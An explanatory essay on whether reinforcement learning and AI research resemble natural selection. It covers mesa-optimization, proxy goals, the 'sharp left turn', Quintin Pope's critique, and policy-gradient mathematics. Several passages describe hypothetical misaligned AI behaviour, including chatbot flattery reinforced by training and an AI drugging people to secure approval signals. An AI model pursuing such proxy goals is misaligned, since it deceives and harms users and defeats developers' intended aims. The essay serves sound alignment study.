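# Do Reinforcement Learning and AI Research Work Like Natural Selection?

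## What is the evolution analogy, and why do critics reject it?

The evolution analogy is an argument that treats human evolution as a precedent for AI development. Over hundreds of millions of years, natural selection favoured whichever animals left the most descendants. Yet the humans it produced care about food, friendship, sex and music, and hardly at all about how many copies of their genes exist. People who use the analogy expect that developers will likewise select for one thing and get an AI system that pursues another. Critics answer that AI training differs so much from natural selection that we can learn nothing about AI from the human case, and much of the dispute is about how developers train models.

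### How developers train a language model

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, called weights, determine those probabilities. The weights start out random, so the output is gibberish at first, and training is the process of changing them.

The standard method is gradient descent. Developers choose a loss, a number that is high when the model does badly. For next-word prediction the loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the word which really came next, so it stands at about 2.3 if the model gave that word one chance in ten and at about 0.7 if it gave it one in two. Calculus then yields, for each weight separately, how fast the loss would rise or fall if that weight went up slightly and all the others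 stayed where they were. The list of these numbers is the gradient. Every weight $w$ moves a small step in the direction that lowers the loss $L$:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

The learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Then the next batch of text arrives and the cycle repeats.

In gradient descent, one backward pass through the network gives a direction for changing all the weights together, without any competition between variants. Natural selection needs random variants, and it takes a generation to find out which of them leave offspring. But both processes work through small changes that help immediately, without foresight, and both can produce working machinery that nobody understands.

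Pretraining is the first stage of building a current model. The model learns to predict trillions of words, most of them written by people, as gradient descent corrects each prediction. The resulting model has learned a great deal and can continue almost any document, but it is a text predictor and makes an unreliable assistant.

The analogy fits reinforcement learning from human preferences better than it fits earlier training, in which the model learns to copy a given text. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answer, the answer receives a score (the reward), and the algorithm changes the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. To get the scores, developers ask people to compare pairs of answers, then train a second network, the reward model, to predict which answer people will prefer. The reward model can grade far more answers than people could read.

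A further stage applies reinforcement learning to tasks that a computer can check, such as math problems with known answers or programming tasks with automatic tests. The model writes many attempts, often with many intermediate steps, and a program checks the results. The reward is typically an outcome reward, which depends on the final result, not the steps. This kind of training produced the "reasoning models" that appeared in late 2024.

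Gradient descent changes the weights in all of these stages, but the information it uses differs. In pretraining, the text supplies the right answer word by word, while in reinforcement learning the model generates its own behaviour and the reward measures only how well that behaviour did.

### The analogy as its proponents state it

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) gave the analogy its technical vocabulary in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They define an optimizer as a system that searches possibilities for ones that score well on some criterion represented inside the system. Gradient descent is an optimizer because it searches through settings of a network's weights. A trained network might also be one if, for example, it had learned to compare plans before acting. They call the training algorithm the base optimizer and such a network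 a mesa-optimizer, from the Greek for "below". Developers write the base optimizer's objective, but the mesa-optimizer's objective, or mesa-objective, is whatever happened to produce good performance during training.

Evolution is their example. Selection is the base optimizer, and its objective is roughly inclusive genetic fitness, which is an organism's success in getting its genes into later generations through its own offspring and those of its relatives. ("Objective" is shorthand here, since evolution has no mind and therefore no aims.) Plants carry out fixed routines that selection has tuned. Human brains search and plan, so they count as mesa-optimizers, but they pursue goals other than fitness. For example, a couple can use the ability to plan, which selection produced, to avoid having children, leaving their fitness close to zero.

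Hubinger and colleagues also sketch why a base optimizer would produce another optimizer in the first place. Suppose the world contains $N$ kinds of situation, each of which calls for different behaviour, and the base optimizer has a budget of $P$ bits of optimization, a bit being enough to halve the range of options. It can spend $f(x)$ of the budget on a learner that does $x$ bits of optimizing for itself in whatever situation it meets, and must spread the rest over all $N$ situations. Each situation then receives

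$$\frac{P-f(x)}{N}+x.$$

If each extra bit of inner optimization requires more outer optimization than the last, this sum peaks where $f'(x)=N$, or where the budget runs out. The inner optimizer is therefore worth improving until one more bit of inner optimization requires $N$ bits of outer optimization, a point that comes later in a more varied world. The paper offers this as a toy model with questionable assumptions, and a footnote calls the comparison with evolution "an evocative analogy (and, to some extent, an existence proof)" that would not survive intense scrutiny. The paper also notes that selection acts on DNA, which builds a brain only indirectly, while deep learning sets the weights themselves. Critics later built their case on this difference.

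Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rely more heavily on the analogy. It is the basis of "You Don't Get What You Train For", the fourth chapter of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (AI Frontiers, 2025) recounts the main example. Early humans who sought out energy-rich food survived more often, but selection favoured a liking for the taste of sugar rather than a desire for energy. Their descendants invented sucralose, which satisfies that taste but contains no energy. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developers likewise cannot directly give an AI a wish to help people. Developers reward outward signs, such as expressions of approval, and a sufficiently powerful AI might find that drugging people is the best way to secure those signs.

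*Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, an online supplement to the chapter, uses squirrels to explain why natural selection produced tastes rather than the aim of passing on genes. A squirrel that hoarded nuts as part of a plan to pass on its genes would need to understand winter, hunger, mating and the links between them. Its ancestors had to survive winter long before any of them had a brain capable of that, so they evolved an instinct to bury nuts instead. Yudkowsky and Soares think that gradient descent likewise reinforces whatever mechanism most easily produces better behaviour at the moment. They cite the flattery of recent chatbots as an example, arguing that training often reinforced pleasing the user and produced something like an urge to flatter.

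*Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, another of the supplements, does not claim that the two processes match in detail. It notes that selection had to fit everything into 3 billion DNA bases, about 750 megabytes, at a rate of a handful of bits per generation, while gradient descent adjusts every parameter on every batch. But it treats this difference as a reason for concern. It argues that real friendly feelings are a compact way to make a creature look friendly, and a small genome needs compact solutions, whereas a network with room for vast numbers of conversational patterns can look friendly without the feelings. This argument is a guess about which solutions gradient descent reaches easily, and the supplement gives no measurement to support it. Still, it means that the size gap alone doesn't show whether there is more or less reason for concern.

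### Three conclusions

People draw at least three conclusions from the human case, and an objection that defeats one of them can leave the others standing.

Conclusion A is that a system selected for X need not want X, even if it comes to understand X. Soares, in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), emphasizes the point about understanding. Apes could not have eaten or mated for the sake of genetic fitness, because they could not reason about it. Humans can, but when they learned the theory they kept their appetites and invented condoms instead of calculating what to eat. It is hard to deny that such a mismatch is possible. *The Evolution Argument Sucks*, a critical essay, accepts that selection by a criterion can produce goals other than fulfilling that criterion, but holds that the example of evolution supports nothing stronger. Predicting that a large mismatch is likely requires a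 further argument about how AI training works.

Conclusion B is that such a system instead pursues correlates of X, which diverge from X in new conditions. Sweetness is the standard example. Hubinger and colleagues give an artificial one, in which a program learns to run mazes and earns 1 point for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. Every door in training is red, so "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same score, and success in training can't show which aim the program learned. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects, it may go competently to the wrong thing. Soares added on the Clearer Thinking podcast that new technology widens the gap. He said a small difference between what people pursued and what kept them healthy became a big one once they could manufacture Oreos.

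Conclusion C is that capability can jump once the learning inside a system outpaces the process that built the system. Soares calls this jump the "sharp left turn". He points out that humans reached the moon without many generations of selection for rocket engineering, and that with their machines they surpassed every other species in airspeed, altitude and cargo. He also claims that alignment (the match between a system's aims and its developers' aims) will not keep up. Accurate thinking is useful in almost every environment, so many kinds of training push towards it, while nothing comparable pushes a system's aims towards those of its developers. In Soares's essay, the jump comes when intelligence becomes general enough to work far outside its training. The more specific account, in which a fast inner learner overtakes a slow outer process, is his best-known critic's reconstruction of the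 argument.

### Quintin Pope's case against the analogy

That critic is the alignment researcher Quintin Pope. He argued against conclusions A and B in a 2022 post and against C in a 2023 post, acknowledging the influence of a similar argument by Steven Byrnes.

The earlier argument starts from the limits on what selection could shape. Genes specify a way of learning and a set of rewards (pleasure at sugar, pain at injury), but not an adult's values, which form over a lifetime as the person learns from their surroundings. Once the learning process, the rewards and the surroundings are fixed, evolution has no further influence on what the person comes to care about. Pope explains the taste for ice cream this way. Selection left humans with reward circuits that respond to sugar, fat and salt. When someone eats ice cream, these circuits fire, and the person becomes more inclined to seek it out.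 Once those circuits exist, the process is ordinary reinforcement learning, and the person ends up liking exactly what the circuits rewarded.

He adds that selection could not have produced people who want genetic fitness, because no ancestral human had the concept. People therefore could not differ in how much they valued it, and selection acts only on traits that vary. From the start of training, an AI that learns from human writing is exposed to the concepts its developers care about. On this view, the human failure to want fitness is evidence about genomes but only weak evidence about training in general.

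In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope (2023) objects to B because the usual examples compare the wrong things. The human case would be like a trained model that goes wrong in new conditions only if the same people had learned in the ancestral world and then acted in the modern one. But people alive today learned in the modern world. Pope treats ancestral and modern humans as separate training runs of the same learning system on different data. It is no surprise that the two groups behave differently, and the difference reveals little about how a single trained system will behave when its circumstances change.

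Pope prefers to compare AI training with what one brain learns in one lifetime. In 2022 he guessed that about 60 per cent of the useful evidence about how training shapes values came from lifetime learning and about 4 per cent from evolution, and he later moved much of the weight to experiments on AI systems themselves. He accepts that conclusion A still holds under this comparison. Most people would refuse to press a button that would drive their reward circuits to the maximum but also kill someone they love, which shows that they do not want reward itself even though rewards shaped them. But he disputes the bleak reading of this. Someone who grew up fond of dogs wants a future with dogs in it, so people's values are recognisably related to the experiences that formed them, and he doubts that greater capability alone would change this.

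Pope's 2023 post addresses the jump in capability. He argues that in most animals, each generation learns a great deal, but that learning is lost when it dies, and only a slight shift in gene frequencies carries over. Humans, however, passed part of what they learned to the next generation through speech, teaching and eventually writing.

He roughly estimates the difference. If a brain makes two updates a second and a generation lasts 20 years, one person makes about 1.2 billion updates in the time natural selection makes one. Even if only one part in 10,000 of that learning survives in the culture, culture still changes about 100,000 times faster than genes. These figures are only illustrations, because nobody knows how to weigh a change in a brain against a change in a gene pool. But the conclusion would hold even if they were off by a factor of a thousand, since it requires only that lifetime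 learning be vastly faster than selection and that almost all of that learning used to be lost.

The human jump then needs no general law about intelligence. Billions of times more optimization went into the inner process, the brain's learning, than into the outer one, and for most of history the results vanished at death. As soon as some of them could accumulate, progress took off. Pope lists what an AI developer would have to do to set up the same situation:

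1. Deliberately build an inner learner whose own training signal contains no mention of what the developer values. In the human case the inner learner is the brain, and its signals of prediction error and reward make no mention of genetic fitness.
2. Give the inner learner billions of times more optimization than the outer process receives.
3. Let the inner learner run without supervision, limits or correction from the outer process. Natural selection does not step in when a person starts to learn something that will lower their fitness.

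Pope says no sane developer would divide effort so unevenly, even one who cared only about capability, because it wastes computing power. The best way known to use a fixed amount of computing power is to train one large model after tuning the method on small ones. OpenAI predicted some aspects of GPT-4's performance from models that used between a thousandth and a ten-thousandth of the computing power, and Pope doubts that all the tuning together used as much as the final run. He thinks experiments with nested learning also support his view. One well-known method used 10 to 40 times more computation on its inner loop than on its outer loop, and later researchers got about the same performance after removing nearly all of the inner part. He concedes that developers train each new model from scratch, but argues that each one uses so much more computation than its predecessor that reusing the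 old work would add little.

From this he concludes that if the mechanism behind the human jump is known, and AI development lacks it, the human jump is no evidence about AI. The inference is valid, but his argument depends heavily on his having found the whole mechanism, and his evidence about AI describes practice in early 2023, before the reasoning models. He also doesn't rule out rapid progress by other routes, such as AI systems that contribute to AI research or gather their own training data. He expects both to bring smaller jumps than culture brought to humans, and to leave developers room to experiment along the way.

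The remaining difference, which critics now stress most, is that selection could only adjust the genes that build a learner, while gradient descent edits the learner itself, including whatever it has learned so far. This is the main theoretical objection in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025), which the founders of the AI company Mechanize wrote in response to the book. They argue that selection has only coarse control over motives because the genome holds none of what an animal learns in its lifetime. They liken evolution to training an algorithm that then trains a network, and direct training to raising a child. If a child grows up in a culture where everyone condemns lending at interest, they argue, you can reliably predict that the child will condemn it too. This is also an analogy, and it shows that upbringing can transmit a value to creatures whose genes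 already equip them to absorb values from the people around them. Experiments on networks are needed to find out whether gradient descent affects a network as predictably.

### Two replies

One attempt to restore the analogy applies it to the training loop, in which a single model's weights are repeatedly updated. On this view, gradient descent in pretraining looks little like selection, but reinforcement learning does resemble it. The model produces many different attempts, the reward favours some of them, and the favoured kinds become more common, much as successful variants spread through a population. The reward depends on what an attempt achieved and not on the motive behind it, just as a squirrel's survival through the winter depended on its burying nuts and not on why it did so. Buckman, in *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, defends a broader analogy that covers all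 gradient training. He compares gradient descent to evolution, and human learning to in-context learning, which is what a model picks up from the text in front of it while its weights stay fixed.

The other attempt focuses on the research loop, the cycle in which developers change a training method, run it, compare the results and keep what worked. What a model learned in a discarded run is lost, but the recipe survives into the next round, roughly as genes outlast the animals that carry them. Yudkowsky and Soares write that humans in AI development play the role of natural selection rather than that of an engineer. Hendrycks (2024), in *Introduction to ML Safety*, a set of course slides, argues that AI models meet the formal conditions for evolution by natural selection: people copy and modify them, they differ in ways that affect how widely others adopt them, and people and circumstances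 favour the fitter ones. The two attempts are independent, because a laboratory could keep and discard training runs by their test scores without using reinforcement learning, or train a single model once by reinforcement learning without ever revising its method.

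## Is a policy-gradient update a form of natural selection?

The reply that applies the evolution analogy to the training loop depends on the claim that reinforcement learning changes a model's mix of behaviours as natural selection changes a population. Most reinforcement learning on language models uses some version of the policy gradient, a method that makes actions with above-average reward more likely, so we can check this claim mathematically by working out how such an update changes the probabilities of different actions.

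Suppose a model responds to a math problem by guessing with probability 0.90, refusing with probability 0.09 and working the problem out with probability 0.01. Working it out earns a reward of 1, and guessing and refusing earn 0.

### What counts as selection

The evolutionary biologist Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions: individuals in a population differ in form, physiology or behaviour; those differences affect how well they survive and reproduce; and fitness is heritable, meaning that parents who contribute a lot to later generations tend to have offspring who do so too. The philosopher Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, calls this perhaps the most commonly cited summary of the theory. The conditions don't refer to genes, and Lewontin thought the same logic predicted change at every level of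 biological organization.

The example meets these conditions if we treat the probabilities as shares of a population. The responses vary, the variants earn different rewards, and a worked solution will earn the same reward tomorrow as today. But the example lacks reproduction, because a worked solution has no offspring. Instead, the training algorithm uses its score to change the weights, which then produce the next batch of responses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* distinguishes replicators, which make copies of themselves, from interactors, which meet their environment as wholes and so affect which replicators get copied. A model's response is plainly an interactor, since the grader scores it as a whole, but it is much less clear what the replicator is.

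A more exact definition comes from the Price equation, which George Price worked out in 1970. Let $z$ be some trait of an individual, $w$ its number of offspring, and a bar the average over the population. Then the average trait changes from one generation to the next by

$$\Delta\bar z=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w,z)}{\bar w}+\frac{\mathrm{E}(w\,\Delta z)}{\bar w}.$$

Biologists attribute the first term to selection, and its covariance is positive if individuals with more of the trait leave more offspring. In the second term, $\Delta z$ is the difference in the trait between an individual and its offspring, so this term measures the change that occurs in transmission. Suppose half the finches on an island have 10 mm beaks and leave one chick each, and the other half have 12 mm beaks and leave three. The average number of chicks is 2 and the covariance is 1, so selection lengthens the average beak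 by 0.5 mm, from 11 mm to 11.5 mm. If every chick's beak is also 0.2 mm shorter than its parent's, the transmission term is −0.2 mm and the new average is 11.3 mm. The equation is an identity that holds for any population with parents and offspring, so it can't be used to predict anything until someone supplies the covariance.

Godfrey-Smith later argued in his 2009 book *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* that a population can be Darwinian to a greater or lesser degree. In the clearest cases, offspring closely resemble their parents, similar variants have similar fitness, and individuals succeed because of their own traits rather than luck or location. Other cases meet the minimum conditions but score low on some of these measures. A model's responses to one problem would score high on resemblance, because a refusal remains a refusal from one update to the next, but they are a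 marginal case on any view that requires individuals to have parents.

Psychologists were using a looser notion of selection decades ago. Skinner (1984), in *Selection by consequences*, first published in 1981, describes operant conditioning, in which an animal repeats what brought it food or relief, as "a second kind of selection by consequences". His third kind is the evolution of cultures. He thought that selection by consequences existed "only in living things, or in machines made by living things", which could include a trained network. He also remarked that behaviour produced by natural selection worked well only in conditions like those in which it arose, which is close to conclusion B of the evolution analogy. Donahoe (2012), in *Reflections on Behavior Analysis and Evolutionary Biology*, still groups the two fields as "selectionist sciences", which explain complex results by the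 accumulated effects of simple processes.

Every policy-gradient update is selection by definition in Skinner's sense, because the consequences of an action change how often the model takes it. But that sense is so broad that meeting it shows little about whether the update resembles natural selection. A stricter test is whether the action probabilities change as the shares of competing types in a population would.

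### Where the replicator equation comes out exactly

The standard model of selection is the replicator equation. If type $a$ has share $x_a$ and fitness $f_a$, and the average fitness is $\bar f$, then

$$\frac{dx_a}{dt}=x_a\,(f_a-\bar f).$$

A type grows in proportion to how common it is, because each member reproduces, and in proportion to its fitness advantage over the average.

To compare this with a policy gradient, we need to know how a model stores its probabilities. For each action it computes a number $y_a$, the logit, and then turns the logits into probabilities with the softmax function:

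$$p_a=\frac{e^{y_a}}{\sum_b e^{y_b}}.$$

Only differences between logits matter, since adding 5 to all of them changes nothing. For now, let training set each logit separately, as it could if the model were simply a table of numbers. Write $\bar r$ for the average reward, which is 0.01 in the example, and $A_a=r_a-\bar r$ for the advantage of an action. Working the problem out has an advantage of 0.99, and guessing and refusing have an advantage of −0.01 each. However the logits move, the chain rule gives

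$$\frac{dp_a}{dt}=p_a\left(\frac{dy_a}{dt}-\sum_b p_b\frac{dy_b}{dt}\right),$$

so an action gains probability when its logit rises faster than the average logit.

The slope of the average reward with respect to a logit is $p_aA_a$. The ordinary policy gradient moves each logit in proportion to this slope. The natural policy gradient first corrects the slope for the fact that equal changes in the logits can produce very unequal changes in the probabilities. It does this with the Fisher information matrix $F$, which measures how strongly the probabilities respond to each logit, and looks for the movement that satisfies $F\,\dot y=\nabla\bar r$. For a softmax, $F$ has entries $p_a(1-p_a)$ on the diagonal and $-p_ap_b$ elsewhere. Moving every logit at a rate equal to its advantage solves the equation, because advantages average to zero under the policy. Putting $dy_a/dt=A_a$ into the chain rule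 then leaves

$$\frac{dp_a}{dt}=p_aA_a=p_a\,(r_a-\bar r),$$

which is the replicator equation with probability for share and reward for fitness. In the example, working the problem out gains probability at a rate of 0.0099, guessing loses it at 0.0090 and refusing loses it at 0.0009.

The Price equation also applies. The average of any measurable property $u$ of the responses changes at the rate $\mathrm{Cov}(u,r)$, plus a transmission term that is zero as long as each response keeps its properties. Suppose guesses and refusals are 20 words long and worked solutions are 320. The covariance between length and reward is then 2.97, so the average response grows by about three words per unit of time, even though the reward does not take length into account. If $u$ is the reward itself, the covariance is the variance of the reward, so improvement stops when all the responses score the same, whether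 they all succeed or all fail.

Real training takes discrete steps and involves many situations. *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs* (2025) gives the corresponding form of the natural policy gradient, in which one step multiplies each action's probability by $e^{\eta Q}$ and then rescales the probabilities so that they sum to 1. Here $\eta$ is the step size and $Q$ is the expected total reward after taking that action in that situation. Actions compete in this way in every situation the model can meet, and these competitions affect one another because the reward that follows an action depends on what the policy does next. Fitness in nature likewise depends on what the rest of the population does.

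Economists derived the same equation without using a gradient. Börgers and Sarin (1997), in *Learning Through Reinforcement and Replicator Dynamics*, studied a learning rule from 1950s psychology. In a simple version, a player who tries an action and earns a payoff $u$ between 0 and 1 moves that action's probability a fraction $\theta u$ of the way to 1 and shrinks all the others in proportion. The probability $p_a$ of action $a$ therefore rises by $\theta u_a(1-p_a)$ when the player tries $a$, and falls by $\theta u_bp_a$ when the player tries another action $b$. Averaged over the player's possible choices, the change is $\theta p_a(u_a-\bar u)$. In the example, this is $0.0099\,\theta$ for working the problem out, as before.

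Chance affects any single run of the rule, as it does a small population. Börgers and Sarin proved that the learning process converges to the replicator equation in a continuous-time limit. In a working-paper version, they add that this is true only under certain conditions. Otherwise, the process is also affected by probability matching, in which a learner spreads its choices in proportion to how often each option is rewarded instead of settling on the best one.

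### What the ordinary policy gradient does instead

Developers rarely use the exact natural gradient on large models. The ordinary policy gradient moves each logit at the rate $p_aA_a$, and the chain rule then gives

$$\frac{dp_a}{dt}=p_a\left(p_aA_a-\sum_b p_b^2A_b\right).$$

This is not the replicator equation, and in the example the two give strikingly different results.

| Response | Probability | Reward | Rate of change, replicator equation | Rate of change, ordinary gradient |
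|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess | 0.90 | 0 | −0.0090 | −0.00083 |
| Refuse | 0.09 | 0 | −0.0009 | +0.00065 |
| Work it out | 0.01 | 1 | +0.0099 | +0.00018 |

The probability of working the problem out grows 55 times more slowly than it would under selection. Refusing earns no reward, yet its probability rises more than three times as much as that of the only rewarded response.

Both effects come from an extra factor of $p_a$. A type's share enters the replicator equation once, because twice as many parents have twice as many offspring, but an action's probability enters the ordinary policy gradient twice. The model has to try an action before it can learn from it, so a rare action's logit receives few updates. The softmax then shrinks the change further, because raising a small probability's logit by a fixed amount adds only a little probability. The natural gradient cancels the first factor,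 which comes from how often the model tries the action.

Refusing becomes more likely because guessing is ten times as common. Neither earns any reward, but the model guesses more often, so the logit for guessing falls at 0.0090 while the logit for refusing falls at only 0.0009. Since a softmax depends on the differences between logits, most of the probability that guessing loses goes to refusing. If training continues at the same learning rate, working the problem out reaches a probability of one half after about 4.6 units of time under the replicator equation and about 62 under the ordinary gradient. Under the ordinary gradient, refusals also climb from 9 per cent to about 20 per cent before they start to fall. A higher learning rate would shorten the process but wouldn't prevent this rise in refusals.

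Natural selection and the ordinary policy gradient treat equally fit types differently. Selection doesn't change the ratio between them, though chance can. Under the replicator equation, there are ten guesses for every refusal throughout. The ordinary gradient evens out the ratio between two equally bad actions and widens the ratio between two equally good ones. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) proves the second effect for a toy model in which training adjusts only the shares of a fixed set of policies. If two policies tie for the highest reward and one starts with a larger share, the ratio between them keeps growing. The paper also proves that the share of every policy with less than the highest reward eventually shrinks toward zero. In this model, then, the ordinary gradient and natural selection eliminate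 the same types but follow different routes.

Under the ordinary policy gradient, $p_aA_a$ is the rate of change of a logit. The right-hand side of the replicator equation looks exactly the same, but it is the rate of change of a share, so the match is easy to overstate. *Evolution of Societies via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) derives $p_aA_a$ for a policy gradient in games and notes the resemblance.

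The difference matters in practice. Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019) show this in *Neural Replicator Dynamics* with matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if two coins match. The opponent shows heads for the first 40 per cent of the rounds and tails for the rest, so the learner has to learn one response and then unlearn it. They measured regret, the gap between what the learner earned and what the best single action would have earned over the whole game. For an algorithm called Hedge, which is the replicator equation in discrete steps, regret stayed nearly constant however long the game lasted. For the ordinary policy gradient, it grew roughly with the square root of the number of rounds. When they added a useless third action that always forfeits the round, the policy gradient's regret grew in direct proportion to the number of rounds. After the opponent switched, some probability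 shifted to the forfeit action, much as it shifts to refusals in the example.

Their remedy changes one line of the algorithm so that the gradient calculation bypasses the softmax. Each logit then changes according to its action's advantage, regardless of how likely the policy is to choose that action. When the logits are stored separately in a table, this update is a discrete-time form of the replicator equation. They trained small neural networks on three card games, reversing the sign of all the rewards every 330,000 training steps. In all three games, the modified method got closer to optimal play than the ordinary policy gradient, and did so faster.

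Hennes and colleagues also prove that an ordinary policy-gradient update is exactly a single gradient step towards the population that the replicator equation, which models selection, would produce one short step from now. This holds when distance is measured by the standard divergence between probability distributions. Each update covers more of the distance to that population for common actions than for rare ones.

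### When actions share weights

A language model has no separate logit for each response. The same weights produce every logit in every situation, so an update that raises one of them usually moves others. For two actions $a$ and $b$, let $K_{ab}$ be the overlap between them, calculated by multiplying each weight's effect on one logit by its effect on the other and adding up the products. Under the ordinary gradient,

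$$\frac{dy_a}{dt}=\sum_b K_{ab}\,p_bA_b.$$

With separate logits, $K_{ab}$ is 1 when $a$ and $b$ are the same action and 0 otherwise, which gives the earlier formula. Suppose instead that refusing and working the problem out have an overlap of 0.5, perhaps because both begin with a careful reading of the question. Refusals then grow at about 0.00105 instead of 0.00065, because they get part of the credit for the worked solutions. Geneticists call a similar effect hitchhiking, where a gene spreads because it sits next to a useful one on the chromosome.

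Raab, de Alfaro and Liu (2022), in *Conjugate Natural Selection*, worked out what happens to the natural gradient in this case. If the weights can represent every possible set of probabilities, the natural gradient still follows the replicator equation exactly. Usually they can't, and the replicator equation then demands a population that no setting of the weights could produce. Raab and colleagues compare this to travelling from Rome to Chicago. The straight line runs through the Earth, so a traveller who has to stay on the surface takes the direction that comes closest to it. They prove that the natural gradient is the closest available direction in a precise sense, because it minimizes

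$$\frac12\,\mathrm{E}\!\left[\left(\frac{d\ln p_a}{dt}-A_a\right)^{2}\right],$$

the average squared gap between how fast each type really grows, relative to its size, and how fast selection would make it grow.

The closest available direction may still be a poor match if the weights allow only poor ones. The average also weights each response by its probability, so an error in the growth of a response with probability 0.01 counts only a ninetieth as much as the same error in one with probability 0.90. The fit can therefore be worst for rare responses. Raab and colleagues' demonstration on an optimization problem was also very small, using a bell-shaped distribution described by five numbers. A model with a billion weights has a Fisher matrix with $10^{18}$ entries, so developers have to approximate it. No comparable theorem exists for the ordinary gradient in a large network.

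In one experiment, however, a language model's behavior was largely consistent with the theory of selection. Barzdukas and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, on 1,500 transcripts from two invented characters, Alice and Bob. Every prompt was a multiple-choice science question labeled "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B". Alice answers correctly under label A and refuses under label B, and Bob does the reverse. After fine-tuning, the model began its answer as Alice about half the time and as Bob the other half. The researchers then applied reinforcement learning using only questions with label A, rewarding correct answers regardless of which name the model used.

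The model came to express only Alice. Accuracy under label A rose from 40 to 63 per cent, while accuracy under label B fell from 40 per cent to zero on the same questions. Training on label B instead had the opposite effect. The model already had the skill, and training changed which character it expressed. If training only chose between the two characters, accuracy under label A should double as Alice's share rose from a half to one. In preliminary runs that sampled answers with the usual randomness, it roughly doubled, from 30 to 60 per cent. It rose less in the main results because the researchers always took the model's most likely answer, which exaggerates small initial differences between the characters. The same pattern appeared in three other models, one of them with 27 billion weights.

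The collapse under label B depends on shared weights. In a table with a separate entry for every prompt, rewards for label A would not have changed the answers to label B. In the network, the same choice of character determined both sets of answers, so a trait that was never rewarded became more common along with the one that was. The researchers deliberately created this link by training two characters into the network, each with a useful habit and a useless one, and they don't claim that ordinary training produces such neat links.

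### Selection among whole sets of weights

So far the competing variants have been a model's possible responses. They can also be complete settings of the model's weights, which extends the comparison from reinforcement learning to all gradient training. Buckman uses this version when he claims that, under a handful of assumptions, evolution becomes gradient descent in the limit and the expected change in any trait follows the gradient of fitness. He doesn't list the assumptions, but Oly Sourbut, an AI safety researcher, has published a proof that does.

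Sourbut begins with a genome $x$ that consists of a fixed number of continuous quantities, and a function $f(x)$ that gives its fitness. The parent splits into a faithful copy and a mutant $x+m$, where the mutation $m$ is equally likely to point in any direction. One of the two survives to become the next parent. The mutant's chance of surviving is $s\big(f(x+m)-f(x)\big)$, where $s$ never decreases as the mutant's advantage grows. If the mutation is tiny, the difference in fitness is approximately $m\cdot\nabla f$, the part of the mutation that lies along the gradient. When $s$ is smooth, the expected change in the genome is then

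$$\mathrm{E}[\Delta x]\approx s(0)\,\mathrm{E}[m]+s'(0)\,\mathrm{E}[mm^{\top}]\,\nabla f=s'(0)\,\sigma^2\,\nabla f,$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the mutation in each coordinate. The term with $\mathrm{E}[m]$ vanishes because every mutation is as likely as its opposite. What remains points straight up the gradient. Each actual step is mostly noise, since a random direction in a space of a billion dimensions has hardly any component along the gradient, but on average the noise cancels.

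The proof needs six assumptions: fitness depends only on the genome and never changes, the genome is continuous and has a fixed length, mutations favour no direction, mutations are vanishingly small, the population never exceeds two, and organisms do not exchange genes. Sourbut says that none of these is wholly true of nature. He relaxes the last two in a sketch of a larger population, where sex or some other exchange of genes eventually mixes the whole gene pool, so that every mutation either spreads to all members or dies out. This version does not allow one species to split into two. It also still requires that fitness not depend on the rest of the population. He suggests that real evolution, in which fitness does depend on the rest of the population, looks more like training an AI against copies of itself.

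The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist objected to the word "equivalent", partly because the noise in stochastic gradient descent differs from the noise in Sourbut's model. In stochastic gradient descent, the noise comes from the batch of examples and can be correlated across weights. Suppose some examples push two weights up and others push both down, with an average push of zero. Gradient descent moves the weights up and down together. In Sourbut's model they drift independently, because mutations have no preferred direction and, when the average gradient is zero, selection favors no direction either.

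Another complaint was that plain gradient descent takes a step proportional to the gradient, whereas Sourbut's argument fixes only the direction and lets the length depend on the shape of $s$. If the chance of survival rises smoothly with the mutant's advantage, the expected step is proportional to the gradient, as the formula above shows. But if the fitter of the two always survives, however slight its advantage, the expected step is as long on a gentle slope as on a steep one.

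A broader objection from nostalgebraist was that the equivalence would hold for nearly any method of local search, so he saw little point in it. In a model with no preferred directions, where the algorithm can only test points very close to its current position, only the gradient could determine a direction. He also noted that $f$ is not fitness as biologists now use the word, since they mean the expected number of descendants.

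Sourbut conceded that he had not shown the noise to be the same, but called this a minor detail. A more realistic model, with varying environments, could produce correlated changes. He said developers use many variants of gradient descent that change the step size, and he doubted that the differences among them affected the conclusions people want to draw. He later described his result as placing selection "well within the class of 'stochastic gradient methods'". According to nostalgebraist, whether a detail is minor depends on the conclusion being drawn, and the many variants exist because they lead to different results.

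nostalgebraist is right about the wording, and Sourbut's later description is the better one. The noise also matters more to the evolution analogy than Sourbut allows. The analogy is about cases where several motives would earn the same reward in training, as in the maze where every door was red. Once two motives both earn full reward, the average gradient does not favour either, so the starting point, the path training takes and the noise help determine which one the network ends up with. Two processes that follow the same average gradient with different noise could therefore produce different motives. Experiments comparing evolutionary search with gradient training could test whether this happens in practice.

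Sourbut also thinks his proof lends some support to conclusion A, but that specific evidence about AI will easily outweigh the analogy. He adds that, since his models leave out everything an animal learns in its lifetime, the genome is better compared to a training setup, with its reward model and schedule, than to a finished mind. Pope made much the same point in his main objection.

### How much of the comparison holds

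When a policy has a separate logit for each action and is trained with the natural policy gradient, selection exactly describes how the action probabilities change. For the ordinary policy gradient, selection is only an approximation. In simple cases it correctly predicts which actions lose out, but it can be badly wrong about how the probabilities change along the way, especially for rare actions. In neural networks, the approximation may be close or poor, depending on which behaviours share weights. The comparison fails if selection requires individuals that reproduce, because responses have no offspring and there is only one model.

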